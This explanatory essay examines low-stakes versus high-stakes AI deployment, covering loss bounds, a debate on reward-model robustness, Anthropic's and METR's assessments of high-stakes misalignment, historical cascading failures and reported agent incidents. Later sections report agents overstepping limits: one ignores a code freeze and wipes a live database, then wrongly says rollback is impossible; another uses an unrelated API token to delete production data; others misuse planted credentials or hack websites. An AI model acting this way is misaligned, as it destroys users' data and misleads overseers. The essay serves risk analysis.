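Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers, and the agent can issue refunds of up to $500. Ignoring damage to the shop's reputation, ρ is $500. If k is 1,000 and the constant is 1, customers who discover a message that gets the agent to issue an undeserved refund can use it at most 1,000 times before retraining, which would cost the shop up to $500,000.

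For the grid agent, suppose the worst single command would cost $2 billion, or $500 for each of the region's four million people. With the same latency, ρk is $2 trillion. The bounds on the average loss per decision are:

| Decisions (T) | Support agent | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | $500 | $2 billion |
| 10^8 | $50 | $200 million |
| 10^10 | $5 | $20 million |

The support agent's figures are upper bounds, and the real losses should be far lower. The bound is also uninformative until the agent has made many decisions. No single decision can lose more than ρ, so the average loss can't exceed ρ either. The bound improves on this only when k/√T is less than 1, which means T must be greater than k². With a latency of 1,000, that takes more than a million decisions.

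Realistic latencies make this much worse. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a day makes 1,000 in under 15 minutes, and few companies could retrain a language model that quickly. If the shop retrains weekly, k is 700,000, and T would not exceed k² for more than 13,000 years. ρk would also rise to $350 million, which is high stakes for a shop. In practice somebody would notice the refunds and switch the agent off long before it lost that much, which limits the damage just as a shorter latency would. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting losses.

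The guarantee is useless for the grid agent because it only keeps losses below $2 trillion, which is $500,000 for every person in the region and far more than the grid could be worth. Waiting doesn't help either, because at 10,000 commands a day the agent would need about 2,700 years to make 10^10 decisions, and the bound would still permit an average loss of $20 million per command. Even if the company could retrain the agent after every command, the first disastrous one would already have cost $2 billion.

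Because ρ is a maximum, typical mistakes are a poor guide for a company estimating it for its own deployment. If 99,999 out of 100,000 wrong commands would cost $50 each and the remaining one could wreck a generator, that one command determines ρ. Utility need not be measured in money, so the risk of a single death can also make a deployment high-stakes.

Code is harder to assess than commands, because even an aligned agent would repair a faulty script only after noticing the fault. The estimate of ρ for a script therefore has to include everything the script could do before anyone would realistically find the fault.

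### Why robustness is less urgent when stakes are low

An AI system tends to make more mistakes when its inputs stop resembling its training data. In a low-stakes setting, the developers can let this happen and don't have to predict which questions will confuse the system. For example, when a shop launches a new product, its AI agent might give bad advice about it for a few days before the developers add the bad conversations to the training data. The developers still have to choose a good objective, because retraining improves the agent only if the people or programs grading its answers can tell good ones from bad.

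In a high-stakes setting, the first bad output may be catastrophic, so developers have to find failures before they occur in deployment. Adversarial training is meant to do this. Developers search for inputs that make the system fail, then train it on those inputs.

A 2023 debate concerned how far low stakes remove the need for robustness. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety nonprofit, had argued that even very capable systems would probably remain easy to exploit. Part of their evidence was an opponent they had trained specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and its training used less than 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

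The FAR AI researchers largely agreed with the sceptics about glitches. They did not expect an AI system to cause catastrophic harm as a direct result of someone exploiting it. They were considering dangers to humanity, so their view has little bearing on a grid company's risk of killing a crew. They worried mainly about AI systems that help to train other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate some of a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the main model is trained to get high predicted ratings. If the main model happens to produce outputs that the reward model rates too highly, training will make it produce more of them.

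They also accepted that some flaws would be tolerable. In their example, the reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash. But if someone has put a certain sequence of stickers on the road signs, it gives 3 points for driving round the block repeatedly. An attacker could use the stickers to make the car go in circles, which would annoy the passengers but not kill them. A similar flaw in the score for crashing could kill them.

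Commenting on the FAR AI argument, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep supplying new ratings. When the main model produces bad outputs that the reward model scores highly, human raters mark them down, and the reward model learns from those ratings. In his view, poor robustness just means that developers need more ratings. He thought larger models were getting better at learning from few examples, so the problem should shrink.

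Adam Gleave of FAR AI partly agreed, but he thought the number of extra ratings might be enormous. If people had to correct most of the exploits one at a time, the developers might as well do without the reward model. He also pointed out that models were still vulnerable after researchers deliberately trained them against attacks, so he saw no reason why the accidental version of this training in RLHF should work better. Greenblatt replied that the reward model only has to be roughly right about the outputs the main model is producing at the time, not about every possible output, and that frequent human feedback can keep it that accurate.

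Gleave's most convincing scenario involved a model that developers want to be much better than people at some task. This would take a lot of reinforcement learning, and fresh human ratings for all of it would cost too much. The developers would then rely on the same reward model for long stretches, during which the main model could learn to exploit it. In Christiano's terms, the latency would grow. This limits Greenblatt's argument, but the limit depends on the price of human feedback and how quickly models learn from it. Neither Gleave nor Greenblatt had measured these for such a case.

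Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed less about high stakes. Greenblatt said he had been assuming low stakes throughout, and that adversarial training and similar work seemed good for avoiding high-stakes failures. Gleave doubted that anyone would fully solve robustness and was most interested in designing systems that would not need it. Neither suggested that an operator could put an exploitable system in charge of something like a grid and correct it along the way.

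### How low stakes can still end badly

Christiano warned that a world could be very risky even if every decision in it were low-stakes. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government would have to be made in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people there could not understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still do enormous harm. The harm would build up through many small changes, without a sudden seizure of power.

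Suppose the grid company removes the agent's access to the breakers and only lets it propose changes to the maintenance schedule, which engineers approve each week. In the first week it recommends inspecting one set of transformers every 13 months instead of every 12. The change saves money, adds very little risk and could be reversed at any time. After five years of such proposals, half the equipment may be overdue for replacement. Retraining the agent every week wouldn't help if the engineers had approved each proposal, because their approvals would be the training data.

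The low-stakes assumption also covers more than one company's deployment. Christiano required that all the AI systems in the world together be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. An operator can check its own refund limits, but not whether the world's AI systems meet this condition.

### Accidents and betrayals

Whether a failure is coherent and whether the stakes are high are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

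| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Incoherent failure** | The support agent misreads an order and refunds $500 to the wrong customer. | The grid agent confuses two lines and energises the one where a crew is working. |
| **Coherent failure** | The scheduling agent proposes slightly less maintenance every week because that scores well. | An agent behaves well until it gets access to the breakers, then uses them to cause a blackout. |

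Retraining works well for the misdirected refund, but it helps with the maintenance schedule only if somebody recognises the pattern. In both high-stakes cases, retraining comes too late to prevent the harm.

"High-stakes" covers both accidents and deliberate betrayal because U[t] depends on the system's output and the state of the world at the time, not on the system's motive.

Accidents and betrayals differ in how likely they are to produce the worst command. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the grid agent's commands goes out at a moment when a mistake could cost $2 billion. A random slip will nearly always miss those moments, whereas an agent trying to do damage will wait for one. An operator can also learn something about slips by counting them in ordinary use, but a treacherous agent might have a perfect record until it acts.

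Failures caused by adversarial inputs belong in the top row of the table, but an attacker can time them as carefully as a treacherous agent would. If the grid agent reads text that outsiders can write, such as emails from suppliers, the company should not assume that failures will only rarely coincide with dangerous moments.

### How Anthropic and METR use the term

Anthropic, which develops Claude, assesses the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in its risk reports. The phrase is narrower than it sounds, and its scope changed during 2026. A grid company that buys an agent built on Claude might wrongly assume that the assessment covers its own situation.

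In its February report, Anthropic called this category sabotage, though it included accidents. It described models that write critical code for AI developers or governments and damage those organisations' systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It said a model might do this because it persistently pursues dangerous goals, pursues them only in some situations, or makes "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Anthropic considered this kind of harm very unlikely if people heavily review the models' work, and highly plausible if models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, which is the level of oversight the grid agent has.

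However, the February argument itself contained little about accidents. Three of its four main claims were that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, was unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals or to be able to hide them. The fourth was that the model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm difficult. None of these is an estimate of how likely an innocent mistake is. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

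Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* defines its terms more carefully. The AI blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, that its threat model explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. A computation inside a model counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Misalignment is coherent if it serves some consistent goal and incoherent otherwise. The grid agent's confusion of two lines is neither kind of misalignment, because honestly misreading a label is not objectionable. An "incoherent failure" in the sense used here is therefore not the same as Anthropic's "incoherent misalignment".

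In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment is "high-stakes" if it contributes to one of the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic prioritizes. These include undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and undermining the decisions of major governments. A regional blackout is not on the list, so misalignment that led an agent to cause one on purpose might not count as high-stakes in this sense, even though ρ would be $2 billion.

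Excluding honest mistakes is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a model can be trusted, but it leaves out a way that models could cause harm. Mowshowitz relays an objection from Nate Soares, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, that a model could produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself if it is careless when it starts other agents or trains a new model. Under Anthropic's definitions, this would be a failure of competence followed by a failure of alignment, but someone trying to prevent the harm would need to stop the careless step.

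Part of the August argument closely resembles Christiano's reasoning about low stakes. Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. It expects to stop most reversible threats inside the company because a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. This works only if the early attempts do little damage and someone notices them quickly. Mowshowitz doubts that they would be noticed quickly, citing an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. If each instance of access counts as one decision, the latency for that fault was more than 141,000 decisions.

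Anthropic needs a separate argument for irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company, because catching a second attempt doesn't help if the first succeeded. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop this in future.

Anthropic raised its rating for this category from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The increase cannot reflect greater concern about honest mistakes, because the August report leaves them out.

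METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise describes METR as questioning the method but agreeing with the rating. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

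METR uses "high-stakes" in Anthropic's sense, so its agreement covers misalignment but not slips. Jurkovic and colleagues, writing for METR, thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities make an elaborate betrayal less likely to succeed, but they offer little reassurance about a mistaken switching command.

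## Tracing how one wrong action becomes a large loss

To estimate ρ, the largest loss one decision can cause, an operator has to work out how far the damage would spread. Knowing an agent's permissions isn't enough. Two agents may have the same permission to send commands, but a wrong command can do much more damage if thousands of other machines depend on the equipment it reaches.

Five properties make a single action more dangerous. The system has the authority to take it without anyone's approval. The action takes effect faster than people can react. Nobody can reverse it. Many other systems depend on what it changes. There is no independent check on it, meaning one that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the system. Every command the grid agent sends has the first two properties, because no engineer approves commands one by one. The other three vary from command to command.

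Even an action with all five properties usually needs many further steps before it causes a very large loss. A system pursuing a goal takes those steps itself, but after a glitch something else has to carry the damage further, such as the physics of the equipment, software that repeats or copies the fault, machines that depend on the one that failed, or people who respond to it.

Failures of ordinary software and hardware are a good way to test this, because nobody suspects a faulty chip of having a plan.

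### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the official account in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to stop once an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. When 212 small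 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out new orders for each of them, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

A loop kept adding to the loss, so its size depended on how fast the loop ran and how long people took to stop it. On average it cost about $10 million a minute. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. One attempted repair made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

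An automatic limit would have acted much faster. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. CrowdStrike released a routine update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Television stations went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

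CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to one of the update's rules for spotting suspicious activity. The rule made Falcon examine the 21st item in a list of only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. That part also loads early when a computer starts, so restarting often caused another crash.

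CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but its test rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it. The validator, a separate program that checked each update before release, was written for a list of 21 items, the same mistake that had produced the faulty rule. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which the same fault appears at once in many copies or safeguards that people had assumed were independent.

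CrowdStrike's distribution system delivered the fault directly to all the affected computers. It didn't spread from one to another, so the number of recipients determined the size of the outage. If the company had sent the update to 1 per cent of those machines first and waited for reports, about 80,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases.

The fault didn't spread beyond the machines that received it, and by 29 July about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't estimate the cost. The total was very probably more than a billion dollars, since more than 8 million machines were affected and an average of $125 each would be enough to reach that figure.

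### The North American blackout, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. Some areas had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of the cost to the United States ranging from $4 billion to $10 billion.

Grid operators are supposed to keep the network able to survive the loss of any one important component. If they lose one, they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next loss, if necessary by cutting off some customers. At 15:05 that day the network met this standard and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

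Over the next hour FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, lost three major lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its staff should have readjusted the network after the first loss. But their monitoring and alarm computers had been failing since 14:14, and the staff didn't realise how weak the network had become. At 16:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected and the cascade began. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

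The damage spread because when a line drops out, its power shifts at once to other lines and may overload them. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault, then made things worse. The fourth line had no short circuit, but it was so overloaded, and its voltage so low, that its relay's measurements looked like those from a distant short circuit. The relay therefore disconnected the line, as it was designed to do.

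A simple model shows how a network can go from safe to dangerous within an hour. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is less than 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

1/(1 − *R*)

failures, counting the first. The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *R* reaches 1, the cascade can keep growing until it hits a barrier or runs out of equipment. Real grids are messier than this, partly because a failure can overload lines far away. But *R* does rise as lines drop out and the rest carry more power, so a command that was harmless at three o'clock could have been disastrous at four.

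People could not have stopped the cascade once it was under way. It ended because the disturbance weakened with distance and because denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed the surges. Parts of the grid also separated with enough generation to supply themselves, in some cases after automatic equipment had cut off customers to bring demand back in line with supply. Northeast Ohio had no equipment to cut off customers automatically when voltage fell. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's modelling suggests that such equipment might have prevented much of the spread.

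### One fault or several?

Each of these losses had more than one cause. Knight's technician missed a server, but the company had also left abandoned code in place, reused a flag and set a limit that it didn't enforce. CrowdStrike attributes its crash to a "confluence" of issues.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. He warned that extra safety devices could add to the problem by making a system more complex.

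The relay in Ohio fits this account well, and so does Knight's repair. The claim that such accidents are inevitable is harder to accept. Better tree trimming would have kept FirstEnergy's lines in service, and the SEC thought a second technician checking the servers could have prevented Knight's loss. Perrow could reply that such fixes only prevent a repeat of the last accident, and Knight's history gives this some support. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

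At Knight and CrowdStrike, one more step was enough to cause the loss because the systems already had weaknesses that nobody had noticed. The cases also give sceptics about glitches some support, since a single fault would not have been enough without those weaknesses. But an operator has to estimate ρ for the system as it is, including flaws that nobody has found.

The blackout is better evidence for the sceptics, because the grid could survive any single loss and failed only after several. But those losses were less independent than they looked. If each of the three lines had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given afternoon, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion. With overgrown trees beneath all three, it could be nearly as high as the chance of losing one.

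### False alarms of nuclear attack

Launching a nuclear missile is the strongest candidate for a single action that could bring down a civilisation. A missile reaches its target in about half an hour or less, nobody can call it back, and the other side has prepared its response in advance. One missile could destroy a city, but whole societies would collapse only if the other side retaliated, perhaps over several rounds. A false warning could start the same exchange if leaders believed it.

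On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attack, showed a huge Soviet missile strike. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the alarm to test data that had got into the live warning system. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off in response. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard.

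The collection quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, then got a call reporting 250 missiles and another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

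A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages used the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in their Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

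According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Secretary of Defense to Carter, this alarm lasted about 30 minutes. Engineers then changed the software to catch the error, but the change did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June.

Independent data stopped the June alarms. The command posts also received signals directly from the satellites and some of the radars, and these showed nothing. The false numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts.

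The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. The usual explanation is that the system had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and reported the alarm as a malfunction.

In all these cases the direct loss was negligible, but people disagree about how close the world came to something worse. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was not close to nuclear war in June 1980. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four went to the next stage, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the last, which would have brought in the president.

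The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms were normal accidents in Perrow's sense and could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater are probably right about what happened, but Sagan's argument is also sound. The direct data was reassuring in June only because the Soviet Union wasn't launching anything at the time. On 15 March it had launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one looked unusual enough to bring in the senior commanders. The alarm would have been much harder to dismiss if the chip had failed that day.

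The November 1979 alarm is also a better guide to AI errors than the alarms of 1980. The test data behind it looked like an attack because engineers had designed it to, whereas the random twos of 1980 looked like a malfunction. An AI system that misread its sensors would probably produce a plausible report too. Officers couldn't rely on the report looking wrong, so they would need to check it against data that had not passed through the same system.

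The fixes did not put an end to false warnings. GAO found in 1985 that they were still occurring.

### What states have promised

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

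A country can vote against the resolution and still support human control. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's dislike of global rules for AI.

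Donald Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen describes a narrower promise, that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and notes that neither government has explained how the promise will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

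At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

A promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't cover the information that the human relies on. A president who had three minutes and a single AI-written summary of the radar data would still formally be in control. None of these commitments specifies how many independent sources must confirm an attack, how much time the decision-maker must have, or how one state could check that another was keeping its word. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that states still have to turn the broad principle into operational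 safeguards.

### Which of the grid agent's commands could cascade?

If the grid company follows the single-loss rule, most of the agent's mistakes will stay local. The dangerous commands are the ones that go beyond what the rule covers.

| Wrong command | What would carry the damage on | Likely extent |
|---|---|---|
| Opens one breaker while the network is secure | Nothing, because other lines can take the load | A local outage at most |
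| Energises a line where a crew is working | Nothing | The deaths of the crew |
| Connects a generator out of step | Very little, because the network can survive losing one generator | A wrecked generator |
| Opens one breaker when other lines are already out | Power shifting to the remaining lines | Possibly the whole region |
| Opens every breaker at a major substation | Power shifting to the remaining lines | Possibly the whole region |
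| Installs a faulty script at every substation | Copying, then physics | Possibly the whole region |
| Breaks the script that raises alarms | Staff who don't know that they need to act | Nothing until something else fails, then possibly the whole region |

Energising a crew's line can't cascade, but the company still has to prevent it.

The last two rows come from the agent's programming work. That work can be dangerous even though it looks safer than operating breakers, because a silent failure in the monitoring software is close to what happened at FirstEnergy. A company that made engineers approve every switching command but let the agent change the alarm scripts freely would guard against only part of the danger.

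The fourth row also gives less reason to hope that a random slip will miss the dangerous moments, because the agent would send more commands during a storm, when lines are failing and crews are repairing them. If the network is weak 1 per cent of the time but 10 per cent of commands go out in those hours, a slip is ten times as likely to happen when the network is weak as it would be if commands were spread evenly over time.

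The 2003 blackout also gives a rough check on the cost. The American estimates come to between $80 and $200 for each of the 50 million people affected, at 2003 prices. At that rate, a similar blackout in a region of four million would cost $320 million to $800 million. A command that cost $2 billion would probably have to do something worse, such as destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

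### How far single faults have gone

Single faults have come at least close to ruining a firm. Knight's loss left it with serious capital problems, and its parent company merged with a competitor within a year.

Single faults have very probably caused a billion dollars of damage, and CrowdStrike's update is the clearest case. The 2003 blackout certainly cost that much, but several faults caused it. A single fault has also contributed to mass casualties. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, after its flight-control software acted on readings from one faulty sensor, though investigators found other contributing causes.

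No single fault has caused a society to collapse. The blackout cut power to 50 million people, but most of them had it back within days. Nuclear war remains the most plausible way for a single fault to cause a collapse, and in every false alarm so far people have had enough time and independent data to prevent it. A state that automated its response, or passed all its warning data through one AI system, would lose some of that protection.

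Nor has any fault led to a permanent loss of human control.

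## Reading the record of destructive errors by AI agents

Knight Capital's router and CrowdStrike's update were ordinary software. AI agents have since made destructive errors too, mostly by deleting data. The record of these errors shows what the agents were doing when they went wrong, which we can only guess at in thought experiments about glitches.

An agent can destroy something valuable in at least three ways. It may make a random slip, such as mistyping a file path, which it would probably not repeat. It may act on a mistaken belief, giving a command that would have made sense if the belief were true. ("Belief" here is shorthand for what the agent's messages and commands imply.) Or it may competently carry out a subtask that nobody wanted done. Only the random slip fits the definition of an incoherent failure neatly, because a mistaken belief may return whenever the agent meets the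 same facts, and a subtask is a goal, though a short-lived one.

### Commands that would have made sense elsewhere

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming platform. After nine days he declared a code freeze. According to Analytics India Magazine, an instruction file also told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. LatestLY reports that the agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push`. Such a command normally changes a database's structure to match the program's code, but this one wiped the live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

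In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it saw an empty database and assumed the command would be safe. If that account is right, the agent misread one result and deleted the data with one command. It could reach the live database because Replit did not automatically separate that database from the development copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and started rolling out that separation over the following weekend.

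The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, and The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as covered by rollbacks. Fortune (2025) describes Lemkin recovering the data manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, he would have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent.

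In a second case, in February 2026, a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community, when it ran `terraform destroy`. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, keeps a list of the things it controls, and this command removes everything on that list. In this case the list was out of date. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

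In July 2026, a developer reworking part of a personal website connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post about what happened. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, the tool Prisma wipes and rebuilds a scratch database, called a shadow database. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead, so Prisma wiped the live database.

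Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. The site lost its users, its reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. Backups and other sources still held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov attributes this to the agent mistaking the live database for a temporary one. The agent may instead have correctly identified the database as live without predicting that a command called "diff" would wipe anything.

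The case with the most deleted files happened in September 2026. A developer of software for analysing stock-option data gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten went smoothly, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last was to rebuild the mirror, a copy of the project used for testing.

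*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror because an existing script could not update it in place. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the working project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live project files.

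The script also damaged the project's local Git history, which programmers use to restore earlier versions, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Antipov mentions no recovery and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports it only as an allegation.

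In all these cases except the stale list, the agent was working with a disposable stand-in, such as a development copy, a scratch database or an old mirror, and destroyed the original. The grid agent could make the same mistake by sending the live breakers a switching sequence meant for a simulator.

Such errors may be less random than they look. The 614 junctions would still have been there on a second attempt, and an agent that failed to check them once might well fail again. None of the accounts describes anyone repeating the job, so finding out how consistent these errors are would take controlled experiments.

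### PocketOS

The best-documented case is that of PocketOS, because both PocketOS and its hosting company published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. In April 2026 the company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the company's system.

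PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It looked for an API token, which lets software send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` command. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

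When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested.

Cursor was running Anthropic's model, but it is another company's product. Some press reports get this wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), for example, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic.

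Crane and Railway also disagree about the key. Crane says that PocketOS created it only to manage web domains, and that every Railway key effectively had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed and that this one gave access to the entire account, but he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a customer could hold a key with full access without realising it.

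The accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they date from different times. Railway stored the customer's backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups appeared to be lost too, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Crane published his post at that point. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated 27 April, likewise describes significant data loss. Railway then recovered the database from its own backups. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that by 30 April both Crane and Railway said the data was back.

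### Is an agent that drops a table pursuing a goal?

One could object that these errors are not glitches, because an agent that deletes a database table is pursuing a subtask. The objection fits the PocketOS case well. The agent chose an aim, found that it needed a key, searched for one and used it. A random error would be unlikely to produce those steps in that order.

The objection is right about how the agent behaved, but it barely supports the claim that only sustained goal pursuit is dangerous. The agent was trying to clear an error message, and nothing in either account suggests that it would have resisted being stopped or returned to the deletion the next day. If a chore like this counts as goal pursuit, then so does nearly everything an agent does, and the claim gives operators no reassurance.

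The subtask does matter for estimating how much harm an agent can do, because an agent pursuing one may find more access on the way. Kaya and colleagues saw this when they gave small open-weight models limited rights to a set of databases and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had rejected one of its requests. This was rare overall, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

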